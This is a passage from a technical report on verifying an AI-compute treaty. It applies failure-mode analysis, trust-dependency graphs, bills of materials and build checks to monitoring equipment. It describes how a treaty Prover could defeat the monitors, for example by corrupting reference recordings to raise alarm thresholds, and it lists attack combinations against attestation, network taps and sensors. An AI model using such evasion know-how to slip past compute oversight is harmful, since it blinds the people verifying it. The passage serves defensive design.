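| Complete, but about 5% of the threshold recordings are training | 0% for the hardest case | No alarms | Silent |

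The second row could be an honest mistake. If inspectors forget to record the idle chip, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip is idle. This mistake makes the monitor useless, but everyone can see that something is wrong.

The third row shows how a well-meant repair could make things worse. An inspector faced with constant alarms might add idle recordings to those used to set the threshold. This would stop the alarms, but it would also stop the monitor from detecting training. Idle recordings look so different from the work Kimpson fitted the software to that they raise the threshold above the scores for training. With this change, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of time-shared training, even though nobody had cheated.

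The fourth row represents deliberate corruption. The threshold is set at the score that 5 per cent of windows exceed, so it rises into the range of training scores once training makes up about 5 per cent of the recordings. Kimpson reached that point by adding 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training, to about 28 minutes of honest recordings. Kimpson also corrupted the other part of the reference, the recordings to which the software was fitted. When training made up 7 per cent of those recordings, the software no longer flagged any training of the same kind.

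A Verifier can look for silent failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would catch the failure in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of Kimpson's undisguised training, compared with all of it for the working monitor. But it would not reveal the corruption in the fourth row, where the software still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training but missed all of the hardest co-located training. The Verifier therefore needs examples that resemble disguised training to test the monitor, even though it can build the monitor without them.

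### The Declaration as a critical component

The Verifier records only the kinds of work that the Prover declares, and trusts that the chip is doing that work during the recording. The Declaration and the reference recording are therefore components of the sensor layer, like the coil and the cable. Each should have its own rows in the worksheet, with "incomplete" and "corrupt" as separate failure modes because the Verifier notices them in different ways.

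Kimpson recommends that the Verifier witness the recording and spread it over several sessions. A reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of honest text generation from other days. Spreading it out is simple enough, but witnessing it is harder because an inspector standing beside a chip cannot see what it is running.

If the inspector relies on chip attestation to learn about the recording session, the sensors are no longer independent of attestation. In the example design, subverted firmware (event F) could then produce a false report about the session and so cause event D as well. The cheapest attack in the previous section combined F, D and an attack on the taps (event T), but the Prover would now need only F and T.

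### Scoring the failures

A full FMEA can have hundreds of rows, so teams need a way to decide which to deal with first. The traditional method gives every failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence how often the cause arises, and detection how hard the failure is to notice, with 10 the worst score for each. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

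RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and teams start with the failures that score highest. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls this method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". It gives all three scores equal weight, so a failure with a severity of 9 and other scores of 2 and 3 has the same RPN, 54, as one with a severity of 3 and other scores of 6 and 3, although the first has far worse consequences. The scores are also only ranks, so a severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a severity of 5, and the product of the scores has no clear meaning.

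Car manufacturers have largely moved on from the RPN. In June 2019, the American and German industry associations published a joint handbook, which AIAG (2019), the American one, called the first international guide to FMEA. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), it replaces the RPN with action priorities. Teams still give the same three scores, but look up the combination in a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection. Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic (2021), in *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management*, set out what each result requires:

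- High: the team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate.
- Medium: the team should do one or the other.
- Low: the team may make improvements but does not have to.

The table separates some failures that have the same RPN. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares scores of 10, 6 and 2 with scores of 2, 6 and 10. Both sets have an RPN of 120, but the first gets a high priority and the second a low one. *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022) points out that scores of 9, 6 and 1 get a high priority even though their RPN is only 54.

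However, the two failures with scores of 9, 2 and 3 and of 3, 6 and 3 both get a low priority, so the new method does not separate them either. A grave failure gets a low priority in the table if it is rare and easy to notice. If the grave failure here were silent, with a detection score of 10 instead of 3, its priority would rise from low to high, which is sensible for a monitoring device.

The occurrence score is a bigger problem for a treaty. Any failure with an occurrence score of 1 gets a low priority, even if severity and detection are both 10. A team might give the theft of a vendor's root key a 1 because nobody has ever stolen one, and the table would require no action. But past frequency is weak evidence of what a Prover will do once a treaty gives it a reason to try. For deliberate failures, analysts would do better to score how difficult the attack is, although teams may still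 disagree about the scores.

### One failure at a time

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is well suited to finding single points of failure because each row describes what would happen if one thing failed and everything else worked. The Department of Defense requires a separate list of these single points of failure.

In the example design, the shared cryptographic library (event L) belongs on that list, but separate worksheets for the three layers would miss it, just as separate trees would. The library needs its own row that lists its effects on all three layers.

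Combinations of failures are harder to find because the method considers failures one at a time, a weakness that Barsalou also notes. The rule about undetectable failures would help the analyst find some dangerous pairs, such as a compromised trusted cluster followed by the theft of the root key, but it would not reveal the attack that combines subverted firmware, defeated taps and a false reference recording. The worksheet lists these as three unrelated rows, each with at least one working layer to compensate, and does not show that a Prover might cause all three on purpose.

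## Drawing the trust-dependency graph

A fault tree ends at its basic events, but those events have causes too, and two events may share a cause. In the example design, the tree ends at C, a compromised trusted cluster, and I, a compromised inspection team. If the same agency vets the cluster's staff and the inspectors, a Prover that gets accomplices past that agency can cause both C and I.

An analyst could add these causes to the tree as further levels, but the tree would repeat a shared cause under every branch that contains it. If different teams draw the branches, they may also give the same agency two names. A trust-dependency graph has one node for each thing, with a line to it from everything that relies on it.

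### Nodes, edges and alternatives

A node can be a key, a vendor, a person or team, a piece of software, a site or a declaration. An edge from one node to another means "relies on". The analyst also has to record whether a node needs everything it relies on or only some of it:

- An AND node needs all of its supports. The network taps are useless without the trusted cluster that analyses their data, however good the devices are.
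- An OR node needs any one of them. The Verifier learns of secret training if attestation, the taps or the sensors raise an alarm.
- A k-of-n node needs at least k of its n supports, as when two of three inspectors must sign a report.

*Revisiting the Complexity of And/Or Graph Solution* (2012) defines graphs of this kind and calls those with k-of-n nodes x-y graphs. The labels describe what a node needs to work, so they are the opposite of those in a fault tree, which describe what makes it fail. The taps are an AND node here because they need every support, but they had an OR gate in the fault tree because losing any one support defeats them.

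The right label also depends on the top event. If the trusted cluster's three computers must agree on every verdict, the cluster is an AND node when the top event is a blocked inspection, but an OR node when the top event is a missed violation, because one honest computer can stop a false verdict.

### A shared compiler and a shared vetting agency

Giving chip attestation its own cryptographic library left the example design with no single point of failure. But suppose both development teams used the same compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), and one agency vets both the cluster staff and the inspectors.

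| Node | Relies on | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm about secret training | Attestation, taps, sensors | OR |
| Attestation | Vendor's root key, firmware, its own library | AND |
| Taps | Tap devices, trusted cluster, inspection team, shared library | AND |
| Sensors | Reference recording, trusted cluster, inspection team, shared library | AND |
| Each library | Its own code, the compiler | AND |
| Trusted cluster; inspection team | Their own staff and equipment, the vetting agency | AND |

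Let K stand for a compromised compiler and V for a compromised vetting agency. A compromised compiler can insert a weakness into both libraries even if their source code is sound. All three layers then fail, so {K} is a new single point of failure. Comparing the source code of the two libraries would not reveal this dependency.

The benefit of the split now depends on how much of the libraries' risk comes from the compiler. Suppose each library still has a 0.05 chance of a flaw, of which 0.01 comes from the compiler. Splitting the library then cuts the risk of undetected training from 0.059 to 0.028, rather than to 0.021, and the compiler accounts for more than a third of the remaining risk.

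Attestation still works when the taps and sensors fail, so V is not a single point of failure. It does add three minimal cut sets, each pairing V with one other failure: a stolen root key (R), subverted firmware (F) or a flaw in attestation's own library (L2). These pairs make little difference at first, because C or I alone already defeats both the taps and the sensors.

The shared agency matters more once the designers try to fix that weakness. Suppose they have the cluster staff and the inspectors check each other's work, so that the Prover must compromise both groups. If C and I are independent, the probability of compromising both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. If 0.01 of each group's 0.05 risk comes from the vetting agency, the probability is about 0.0116, almost five times as high.

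### Finding the nodes that every route needs

A route to a verdict is a set of nodes sufficient to produce one. The example has three routes, one for each layer, and the compiler is the only support that all three share. In graph theory, a node that lies on every route is a dominator. Computers can find the dominators of an ordinary graph very quickly, and fast methods also exist for finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal cuts every path between two points.

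Those methods follow single paths, so they assume that any one support is enough. In the example, an analyst using them would find a path from the vendor's root key through attestation to the alarm that avoids the compiler, and would wrongly conclude that the design doesn't need the compiler. Attestation needs both its key and its library, and the library depends on the compiler. Treating every edge as essential also gives wrong results, because every node then looks like a single point of failure, including each of the three layers.

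Single points of failure are still easy to find. The analyst removes one node, works upwards through the AND and OR labels to see whether an alarm is still possible, then puts the node back and tries the next. A graph with 10,000 nodes needs 10,000 tests. Checking every pair would take about 50 million tests, and every triple about 167 billion, so larger sets of nodes need a better method.

*Revisiting the Complexity of And/Or Graph Solution* proves that finding the set of dependencies with the lowest total weight that satisfies an AND/OR graph is NP-hard, even if every edge has the same weight and no OR node has more than two alternatives. This means no known method is fast in every case. The same kind of search finds the attack with the lowest total weight if the AND and OR labels are swapped. Analysts can use general-purpose logic solvers for such problems. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019),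 from a contest between these solvers, uses the search for critical components in AND/OR graphs as a benchmark.

Loops are another difficulty. The subgoals of Baker and colleagues contain one, because the sensors' test for secret work assumes that the declarations are accurate, while one defence against false declarations assumes that there is no secret work. Merging the nodes in a loop into one, and giving it the cost of the lowest-cost member, can produce the wrong answer, as a small example in *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) shows. The lowest-cost node in that loop costs 3 to disable, but the system survives its loss because a node that relies on it also has an alternative outside the loop. The attacker has to disable a different node, at a cost of 4.

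If nothing outside a loop supports its members, the analyst should count all of them as unsupported, because a Prover could falsify them together without creating a contradiction.

### A structural audit of cloud services

Zhai, Chen and colleagues automated much of this work for cloud computing in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (2014). Cloud companies keep copies of data and programs on several machines, but the copies can share a dependency. In October 2012, a bug on one Amazon storage server disabled applications that their owners had spread over several virtual machines for safety. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*, Zhai's 2015 thesis extending the paper, cites Google's estimate that close to 37 per cent of failures in its storage system were truly correlated.

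The system, called INDaaS, collects dependencies with existing tools. One watches network traffic to find the switches and routers that each server uses, another lists the server's processors and disks, and a third lists the packages that its software needs. INDaaS converts the results to a common format and builds a fault graph from the top down. In this graph, the service fails if all its servers fail, and a server fails if its network, hardware or software does.

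Zhai and colleagues use the term "risk group" for any set of components whose joint failure stops the service, so the minimal risk groups are the minimal cut sets. A risk group is unexpected if it is smaller than the designers intended. For example, if three servers hold copies of the same data, the designers expect the data to become unavailable only if all three fail, so a switch that all three use is an unexpected risk group. By this standard, the example design still had problems after the library split, even before anyone considered the compiler. Three layers should take three failures to defeat, but nine of the 12 minimal cut sets had only two members.

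INDaaS can search for risk groups in two ways. The exact algorithm resembles MOCUS but works upwards from the basic events, pooling the inputs' risk groups at each OR gate and combining them at each AND gate. It finds every minimal risk group, but Zhai proves that finding even the smallest one is NP-hard.

The sampling algorithm flips a coin to decide whether each basic event has failed, then works out whether the service fails. If it does, the algorithm records all the failed components as a risk group. Each round is quick, but the recorded group may include components whose failure made no difference. The researchers ran up to ten million rounds on simulated data centres.

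| Simulated data centre | Exact algorithm | Sampling algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 4,176 devices | 1,046 minutes | 92% of minimal risk groups in 90 minutes |
| 30,528 devices | About 40 hours | About 90% within 3 hours |

Zhai also calculates how many rounds sampling should need. With k basic events and t minimal risk groups, the expected number of rounds before every minimal group has turned up exactly is

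2ᵏ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t).

The example design, with K and V included, has ten basic events and 16 minimal cut sets, so it would need about 3,500 rounds. Each additional event at least doubles the number of rounds. For a graph with thousands of nodes, the formula gives no useful guarantee, so the case for sampling depends on the measured results.

A cloud operator can probably accept missing one risk group in ten, but a miss is more serious for a Verifier, because a Prover needs only one missed group. The Verifier could test every node individually to rule out single points of failure, and use sampling only for larger sets of nodes.

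Two of the case studies show how easily unexpected risk groups arise. In a model of a real data centre's network, only 27 of the 190 possible pairs of racks had no unexpected risk groups, so an operator who picked a pair at random would have had a 14 per cent chance of avoiding them. In a small cloud that the researchers built, both copies of a storage service were on the same server, because the software that assigns copies to servers chooses at random among the least busy ones and had not been configured to keep these two apart.

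Chen, Akkus and colleagues (2017) criticised INDaaS, which their lead author had worked on, for taking hours on large clouds and ignoring the internal structure of applications. *Check before You Change*, by Zhai, Chen and colleagues, describes a later system that audits updates in real time. A treaty would benefit from similar speed, because a firmware update or a new contractor can introduce a shared dependency overnight.

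The audit also depends on what the tools can collect. INDaaS reads lists of installed packages but misses subtler dependencies between programs. Zhai adds that some dependencies, such as power and fibre-optic cables, lie outside a cloud company's control. A tunnel fire in Baltimore in 2001 disrupted internet traffic because many cables ran through the tunnel.

For a treaty, bills of materials could supply many of the hardware and software nodes, and INDaaS has a mode that lets rival companies compare their dependencies privately. But no scanning tool would detect that one agency vets two groups of staff, so somebody has to ask who does the vetting and add that node by hand.

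### Following one request through a reference architecture

The system overview that Cankaya wrote for MIRI in 2026 is detailed enough to map in this way. To meet its requirement of "no single chain of trust", it aims for a design in which, apart from analogue parts that both sides can inspect, "no digital part of the system needs to be mutually trusted". One user's request to an AI model would leave the following trail:

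1. The request reaches a group of AI servers over a cable, and the answer leaves by the same cable. A network tap copies all the traffic without knowing which bytes belong to which request.
2. The tap computes hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The Prover's gateway retransmits them to strip out any hidden signals, and optical splitters let each side check what the other sent.
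3. The Prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a record of what each stretch of hashes represents.
4. Later, the Verifier challenges a random selection of hashes.
5. The Prover feeds the matching data into the trusted cluster, with details such as the model's weights and how many requests the servers were processing together.
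6. Each side's computers check the data against the hashes and the manifest, rerun the computation, and screen the result for violations.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both sides.

If the Prover cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different result, or the computers' results differ from each other, an investigation follows.

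Some parts of this chain, such as the manifest, are less critical than they look. The Prover writes the manifest, but the trusted cluster checks it against the data, so a false entry does not produce a false verdict. A false entry could still do harm if the Verifier used the manifest to choose its challenges, because the Prover could label secret work as routine. The Verifier can avoid this by choosing at random from all the hashes.

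The fast AI chips that rerun the computation do not need to be trustworthy either. A simple, secure computer gives them the inputs but withholds the output that the Prover claimed, so a compromised chip cannot copy the expected answer. This does not protect the screening in step 6, because the Prover wants the verdict "compliant" and a compromised chip can return that without seeing a claimed output. Cankaya wants the secure computers to come from different supply chains but allows off-the-shelf AI chips for the heavy work. If every side bought those chips from one vendor, all the screening would depend on that vendor.

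The screening software may be a shared dependency too. The computers' verdicts have to match, which gives both sides a reason to run the same program, and if that program failed to detect some forbidden traffic, every computer would miss it. The Verifier could recover by screening the stored records again with better software. A weakness in the hash algorithm would be harder to repair. Every computer has to use the same algorithm, so if the Prover could find permitted data with the same hash as forbidden traffic, using computers from different supply chains would not help.

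The remaining dependencies are mostly physical, and the two sides need different things from them.

| Dependency | What the Verifier must trust | What the Prover must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | They copy all the traffic | They carry no secrets out |
| Each side's own processors | Its taps and computers are sound | Its gateways and computers are sound |
| Physical guarding | No connection bypasses the taps | Inspectors and their devices remove nothing secret |
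| Link to the Verifier | No hashes go missing on the way | Only hashes and agreed results travel over it |
| Knowledge of sites | No data centre is missing from the list | – |

Both sides can reasonably trust the splitters. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory. Processors are harder to trust. Each side has to trust only its own, but Cankaya notes that national security agencies take years to secure the signal processors inside a tap's receivers well enough to trust them.

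Every route depends on physical guarding, because the whole trail assumes that the Prover can communicate with the servers only through the tapped cable. Traffic on a hidden connection would never produce a hash. Cankaya proposes optional tests of what the servers hold in memory as a second source of evidence, but those tests need trustworthy devices close to the servers, so they depend on the same guards. Having inspectors of diverse backgrounds watch each other, as suggested, would turn one trusted team into something like a k-of-n node. If a single agency vetted all the inspectors, however, that agency would be the shared dependency again, like V in the example.

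Every route also passes through the link to the Verifier, and Cankaya has not settled where the Verifier's end of that link should be. If the Prover could delete selected hashes in transit, nobody could challenge them later. One way to prevent this is to put an outpost of the Verifier in or near the data centre. Another is for the taps to sign running summaries of all their hashes, so that missing hashes would be detectable.

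Knowledge of sites matters for a different top event, and finding hidden sites is outside the scope of the design.

Cankaya presents the overview as a working draft, invites corrections, and acknowledges what it omits. It assumes the equipment is already in place and working, so it does not specify how to install the equipment securely or protect it during manufacture and transport. It also leaves open how to power the taps and the trusted cluster, and which device should feed data to the cluster's computers before the signal splits. A fault in that device could stop every inspection at once, but could less easily produce a false verdict, because the computers check the data against the hashes.

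### Testing the map against Friedman's list

Critics of verification can point out nodes missing from an engineer's graph. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that verification is never trustless and names seven things the parties must still trust. The essay is about Plan A, the US-China deal that the AI Futures Project recommends, but its list can also be used to test Cankaya's design.

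| Friedman's item | Place in Cankaya's design |
|---|---|
| Declarations of how much computing exists | Outside the design, which covers known sites |
| Monitoring hardware | Largely covered by the cross-checks |
| Inspectors | Every verdict relies on them |
| Classification rules | Left to screening software that the design does not specify |
| Evidence standards | Clear for a missing record, open for other mismatches |
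| Bodies that resolve disputes | Absent |
| The other side's restraint in using inspections to spy | Partly covered, since gateways limit what devices can reveal but inspectors still see the site |

The cross-checks deal thoroughly with only one of the seven, so a map of the equipment covers a small part of what a verdict relies on. This does not refute Cankaya, whose claim is about digital parts. Friedman also objects that monitoring cannot give a state reasons to stay in an agreement as the balance of power shifts. Even a complete map would leave those reasons out, because no verdict depends on them.

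Friedman does not say which of the seven have substitutes, but a graph can show this. Three layers of equipment can substitute for each other, but if the treaty creates one body to decide whether an anomaly was a malfunction or a violation, that body has to rule on every alarm before anyone responds. This makes it a single point of failure, because a Prover with enough influence over it could have any finding dismissed, whichever layer raised the alarm. Giving each member state a veto would make matters worse, since the Prover could then block a finding on its own.

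## Using software and hardware bills of materials as dependency data

Manufacturers can supply much of the data for a trust-dependency graph. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a structured list of the components in a program, and a hardware bill of materials does the same for the parts of a device. If the SBOMs for two monitoring devices include the same library, the devices share a dependency.

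### What the lists record

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with 17 partner agencies, none of them Chinese, sets out 17 fields. Nine describe the list itself, such as its author and the tool that generated it. The other eight describe each component, and these matter most for finding shared dependencies:

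- the producer, meaning whoever created the component
- the component's name and version
- an identifier that works as a look-up key in databases
- a hash of the executable file
- the dependency relationship, which shows what other components it needs

The "producer" field replaces the older "supplier" field, which some people took to mean a distributor. A Verifier would want the names of both the producer and the distributor, because a flaw usually comes from the producer but somebody could tamper with a component at the distributor. Whoever compiles a list should also mark any missing information as unknown or withheld, so a Verifier can see where to ask questions.

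Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a software security organisation. CycloneDX can also describe hardware and cryptography (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026, *Poking Around in the Dark*). A cryptographic bill of materials lists the algorithms, certificates, protocols and keys that a product uses, without revealing the secret keys. It could show that two devices with different libraries rely on the same hash algorithm, which an ordinary software list would miss.

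*A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (CISA, 2023) sets out a format that companies can voluntarily use to list a product's parts. It has fields for the maker and location of each part, and it nests parts inside assemblies, so a buyer can trace a circuit board down to its chips. One of its intended uses is finding "commonalities/single-points-of-failure" in a supply chain. The concern there is interrupted deliveries, but the same fields would help an analyst who is worried about sabotage.

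### Disclosure rules in the United States and Europe

The United States has no general requirement to provide an SBOM. In January 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew a rule that made federal agencies collect security attestations from their software suppliers. Under OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, and they may require SBOMs by contract. An SBOM required from a cloud provider should cover the live system. Some programmes have stricter requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025), companies that want to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme will need component-level lists for their whole supply chain.

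The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require an SBOM as part of the technical documentation for products with digital elements. According to *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026), the duty to report vulnerabilities and security incidents began on 11 September 2026, and the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM will have to list at least the top-level dependencies. Manufacturers will not have to publish it, but regulators can ask for it.

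The Act also exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence. A network tap built for a treaty might fall under that exemption, so the treaty would need its own disclosure clause.

### Merging the lists of three devices

Suppose the makers of the tap, the sensor and the trusted-cluster server in the example design all supply software and hardware lists. An analyst could merge them in five steps:

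1. Collect lists from the same stage of production, because a list generated from source code can differ from one generated from the finished program.
2. Match the names. Two lists may name the same library differently, so MITRE's *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials* (2026) repeats its earlier advice to medical device manufacturers to keep a central database of standard names.
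3. Create one node for each component and draw a line to it from every device that contains it.
4. Follow the dependency relationships and nested parts down to the producers and factories.
5. Pick out every node that two or more devices rely on.

Hashes help with the second step because two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but files with different hashes may still come from the same source code, compiled for two different processors. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 of a library also share most of their code, so the analyst should link both to a common node in case a flaw affects both.

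The table shows an invented result.

| Part | Network tap | Current sensor | Trusted-cluster server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | "cryptolib" 3.2 | Same code, copied into the firmware and not listed | "crypto-lib" 3.1 |
| Network chip | Maker A | Maker B | Maker A |
| Circuit-board assembler | Firm X | Firm X | Firm Y |

A program that only compared the text of the lists would find the shared chip maker and assembler but miss the shared library. Matching the library's different names would show that the tap and the server both use it, but finding the copy in the sensor would require examining the sensor's firmware.

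Maker A and firm X are new to the analysis. Either could sabotage both the taps and the sensors, and maker A could do so through the trusted cluster. Each therefore forms two new minimal cut sets, one with a stolen root key and one with subverted firmware.

The open-source tool GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition) automates much of the merging. It combines SPDX and CycloneDX lists, build records and vulnerability data into one graph, which an analyst can search for every product that contains a given component. The graph does not show whether a device has an alternative to that component, so the analyst still has to add the AND and OR labels.

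### How much the generators miss

Most companies generate SBOMs with software, and different generators give very different results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 real projects and compared the lists in pairs. Even after they standardised the package names, average agreement on which packages a project contained was 7.8 per cent for C and C++, 12.8 per cent for Java and 10.1 per cent for Python. When they ran newer versions of the same tools on the same unchanged projects a year later, average agreement between a tool's old and new lists was only about 50 per cent.

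Disagreement between lists doesn't show which one is right. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the output of three generators with the lockfiles of more than 3,000 projects in two programming languages. A lockfile records the exact version of every package that a project installs.

| Generator | Packages found, JavaScript | Packages found, Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
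| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The low JavaScript figures are less alarming than they look because Syft and Trivy mostly leave out packages that only developers use, for example to build or test the program, and many users want them left out. But for a treaty, a compromised build tool can matter as much as a compromised library. Without lockfiles, both tools produced an empty list. None of the three tools filled in the supplier field, which an analyst would need to find a shared supplier.

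Reichmann and colleagues planted their own components in small programs in six languages, then ran five generators on the programs. Most generators found components that a package manager had installed. None found source code copied into a program, or a library added to a C program by static linking, which merges the library into the executable file. Firmware for small devices is often written in C and statically linked, so generators may do worst on the taps and sensors.

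Finished software also contains files that no package manager accounts for. Reddypalle and colleagues found such files in every popular container image they examined. These images are ready-to-run packages of software, and on average 30 per cent of the files in each were untracked. Most of these are harmless, and a filter for files that could affect security or the program's behaviour cut the number needing review to about 1 per cent of all files. But the remaining files included secret keys for proving a machine's identity, which were the same in every copy of one widely used image, so an attacker could impersonate any machine running it.

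Prado and colleagues found that most discrepancies were systematic. Random omissions would do little harm to the search for shared parts, because if each of three lists had an independent 90 per cent chance of including a part that all three devices contain, at least two would include it 97 per cent of the time. But a generator that cannot detect copied code will miss it in all three devices, and the shared part will then be missing from the merged graph, which makes the generator itself a shared dependency of the analysis. Using several generators helps, but not with copied code, which all five generators in Reichmann's study missed.

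A manufacturer could also exploit these gaps. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites evidence that attackers could manipulate a list by writing project files that the generator misreads. Rosso (2025) found that several of the programs that check lists for known flaws fail silently on valid input. A Verifier could catch some of these failures by planting a known component and checking that it appears, much as it would test a sensor with a known training run.

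### What an accurate list still leaves out

A complete software list for the example design would include the two libraries and probably the chips' firmware. It would include the compiler only if it covered build tools. It would not include the vendor's root key, the reference recording, the inspectors or the agency that vets them.

Attackers have used build tools to compromise software. Reichmann and colleagues give the example of XcodeGhost, a tampered version of Apple's development software that inserted malicious code into the apps people built with it.

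Cloud services are also easy to overlook. If the makers of the tap and the sensor both send updates from the same rented cloud, an attacker who controls that cloud account may be able to alter both devices. CycloneDX has fields for outside services, but a list of a device's software would not normally include the maker's cloud provider.

Purchased chips often contain firmware that the buyer never sees. CISA's hardware framework records who provided it, but not how they made it. A Verifier could try to reconstruct a component list from the firmware itself. *Toward Cybersecurity Testing and Monitoring of IoT Ecosystems* (2025) describes a tool for this and warns that the resulting list is probably incomplete.

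A hardware list also cannot rule out additions, because it covers only what should be in a device. Inspectors would have to take some devices apart to look for them. If one tap in 20 contained an extra chip, dismantling 30 taps chosen at random would give a 79 per cent chance of opening at least one altered tap. The inspectors would still have to recognise the addition, which is much harder if it is a change inside a legitimate chip.

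### Checking that the listed source produced the binary

An SBOM may describe the source code accurately while the device runs something else. Build provenance addresses this by recording which source code a program was built from, which service built it, and the hash of the resulting file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades such records. Its first build level requires only that a record exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so that a malicious project cannot forge its own record.

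The in-toto framework covers the whole chain of production. The project owner signs a plan that names each step and who may perform it. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A Verifier can then check that someone the plan allows performed each step and that the files did not change between steps.

These signatures show who vouches for a build, but a dishonest or compromised build service can sign a false record. The signatures also add shared dependencies, because the makers of the tap and the sensor may use the same build service. That service and its signing key need nodes in the graph.

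Reproducible builds require less trust. Developers remove everything that makes the output vary, such as timestamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file. The Prover and the Verifier could each build the tap's firmware on their own machines and compare their hashes with the hash of the file installed in the tap. If all three match, the published source produced the firmware, unless both sides' build tools share a compromise. The inspectors have to read the installed file directly from the device's memory, because a compromised tap could report the expected hash.

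A compromised compiler, event K in the example, would pass this test. Both sides would use it, and both would get the same bad file. One remedy, called diverse double-compiling, brings in a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler's executable file.

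If the builds are reproducible and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two files are identical. A hidden weakness would make them differ, unless the second compiler contained the same one. K is therefore no longer a single point of failure, because an attacker would have to compromise both compilers. The comparison does not detect ordinary flaws in the source code, since any compiler that has not been tampered with will reproduce them.

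### Whether the lists help attackers

An attacker can use the same bill of materials that shows the Verifier which library two devices share to decide which library to study. If it includes exact version numbers, the attacker can look up known flaws in minutes.

Supporters of disclosure reply that it helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one weak device, and can often identify its components by analysing the software, while a defender has to find every affected device. The Log4Shell flaw in a popular logging library shows how hard that is without good lists. A patch was available after 16 days, but Reichmann and colleagues cite an official US review that expected vulnerable copies to survive for "a decade or longer", partly because organisations could not tell where they had the library. CISA also allows companies to restrict who sees a list, provided that authorised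 users can still get it and use it in their security tools.

The reply is fairly strong for equipment that both sides inspect. The Prover houses the taps and will want to examine them for hidden transmitters, so the Verifier should assume the Prover will learn what they contain. Keeping the lists from everyone else still makes sense.

Bills of materials are less useful for the processors that each side brings to the trusted cluster and has good reason to keep secret. Cankaya's design relies on these processors having little in common, but if the two sides don't share their bills of materials, they can't discover that both use the same library. They would need a way to compare the lists without disclosing them, like the private mode that INDaaS offers to rival cloud companies.

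## Shared keys and cryptographic libraries

In the example design so far, a flaw in the shared cryptographic library (event L) defeats all three layers. Real flaws are usually narrower. A flaw may make secret keys easy to guess but leave hashes sound, or it may help only an attacker who can get close to the device. To work out which layers a flaw would defeat, an analyst has to know what each layer uses cryptography for.

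| Task | Layer | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Signing reports | Attestation | A secret key in each chip, which the vendor's root key certifies |
| Authorising firmware | All three | Each maker's signing key, and the code that checks signatures |
| Committing to network traffic | Taps | A sound hash algorithm, but no secret key |
| Sealing logs against later changes | Taps and sensors | A secret key in each device |

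### Keys that an attacker can guess

In 2006, developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed a few lines from their copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, because they caused warnings in testing tools. According to Schneier on Security's *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux*, this crippled the generator that supplies random numbers for new keys. The only "random" input left was the process ID, a small number the operating system gives each running program. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, counts 294,912 possible keys for each key size, few enough for an attacker to generate them all in advance.

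Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced the flaw on Debian's behalf 20 months after the faulty version appeared. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a user's account of finding it nearly a year earlier and not reporting it. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with vulnerable certificates. Almost six months after the announcement, 30 per cent of the servers that had been vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable.

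A flaw in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon was harder to notice. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found in *ROCA* that the library built RSA keys from prime numbers with a hidden structure. RSA, a signature and encryption method, is secure only if it is hard to factor a large number into two primes, and the structure made this far easier. An attacker needed only the public key and could work from anywhere. Breaking a 2048-bit key cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, and breaking a 1024-bit key cost less than $80.

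The affected chips had carried security certifications since at least 2012. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. The keys came from identity documents, login tokens and the security chips that control how computers start up. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), the authorities in Estonia alone decided to update the certificates of 760,000 identity cards.

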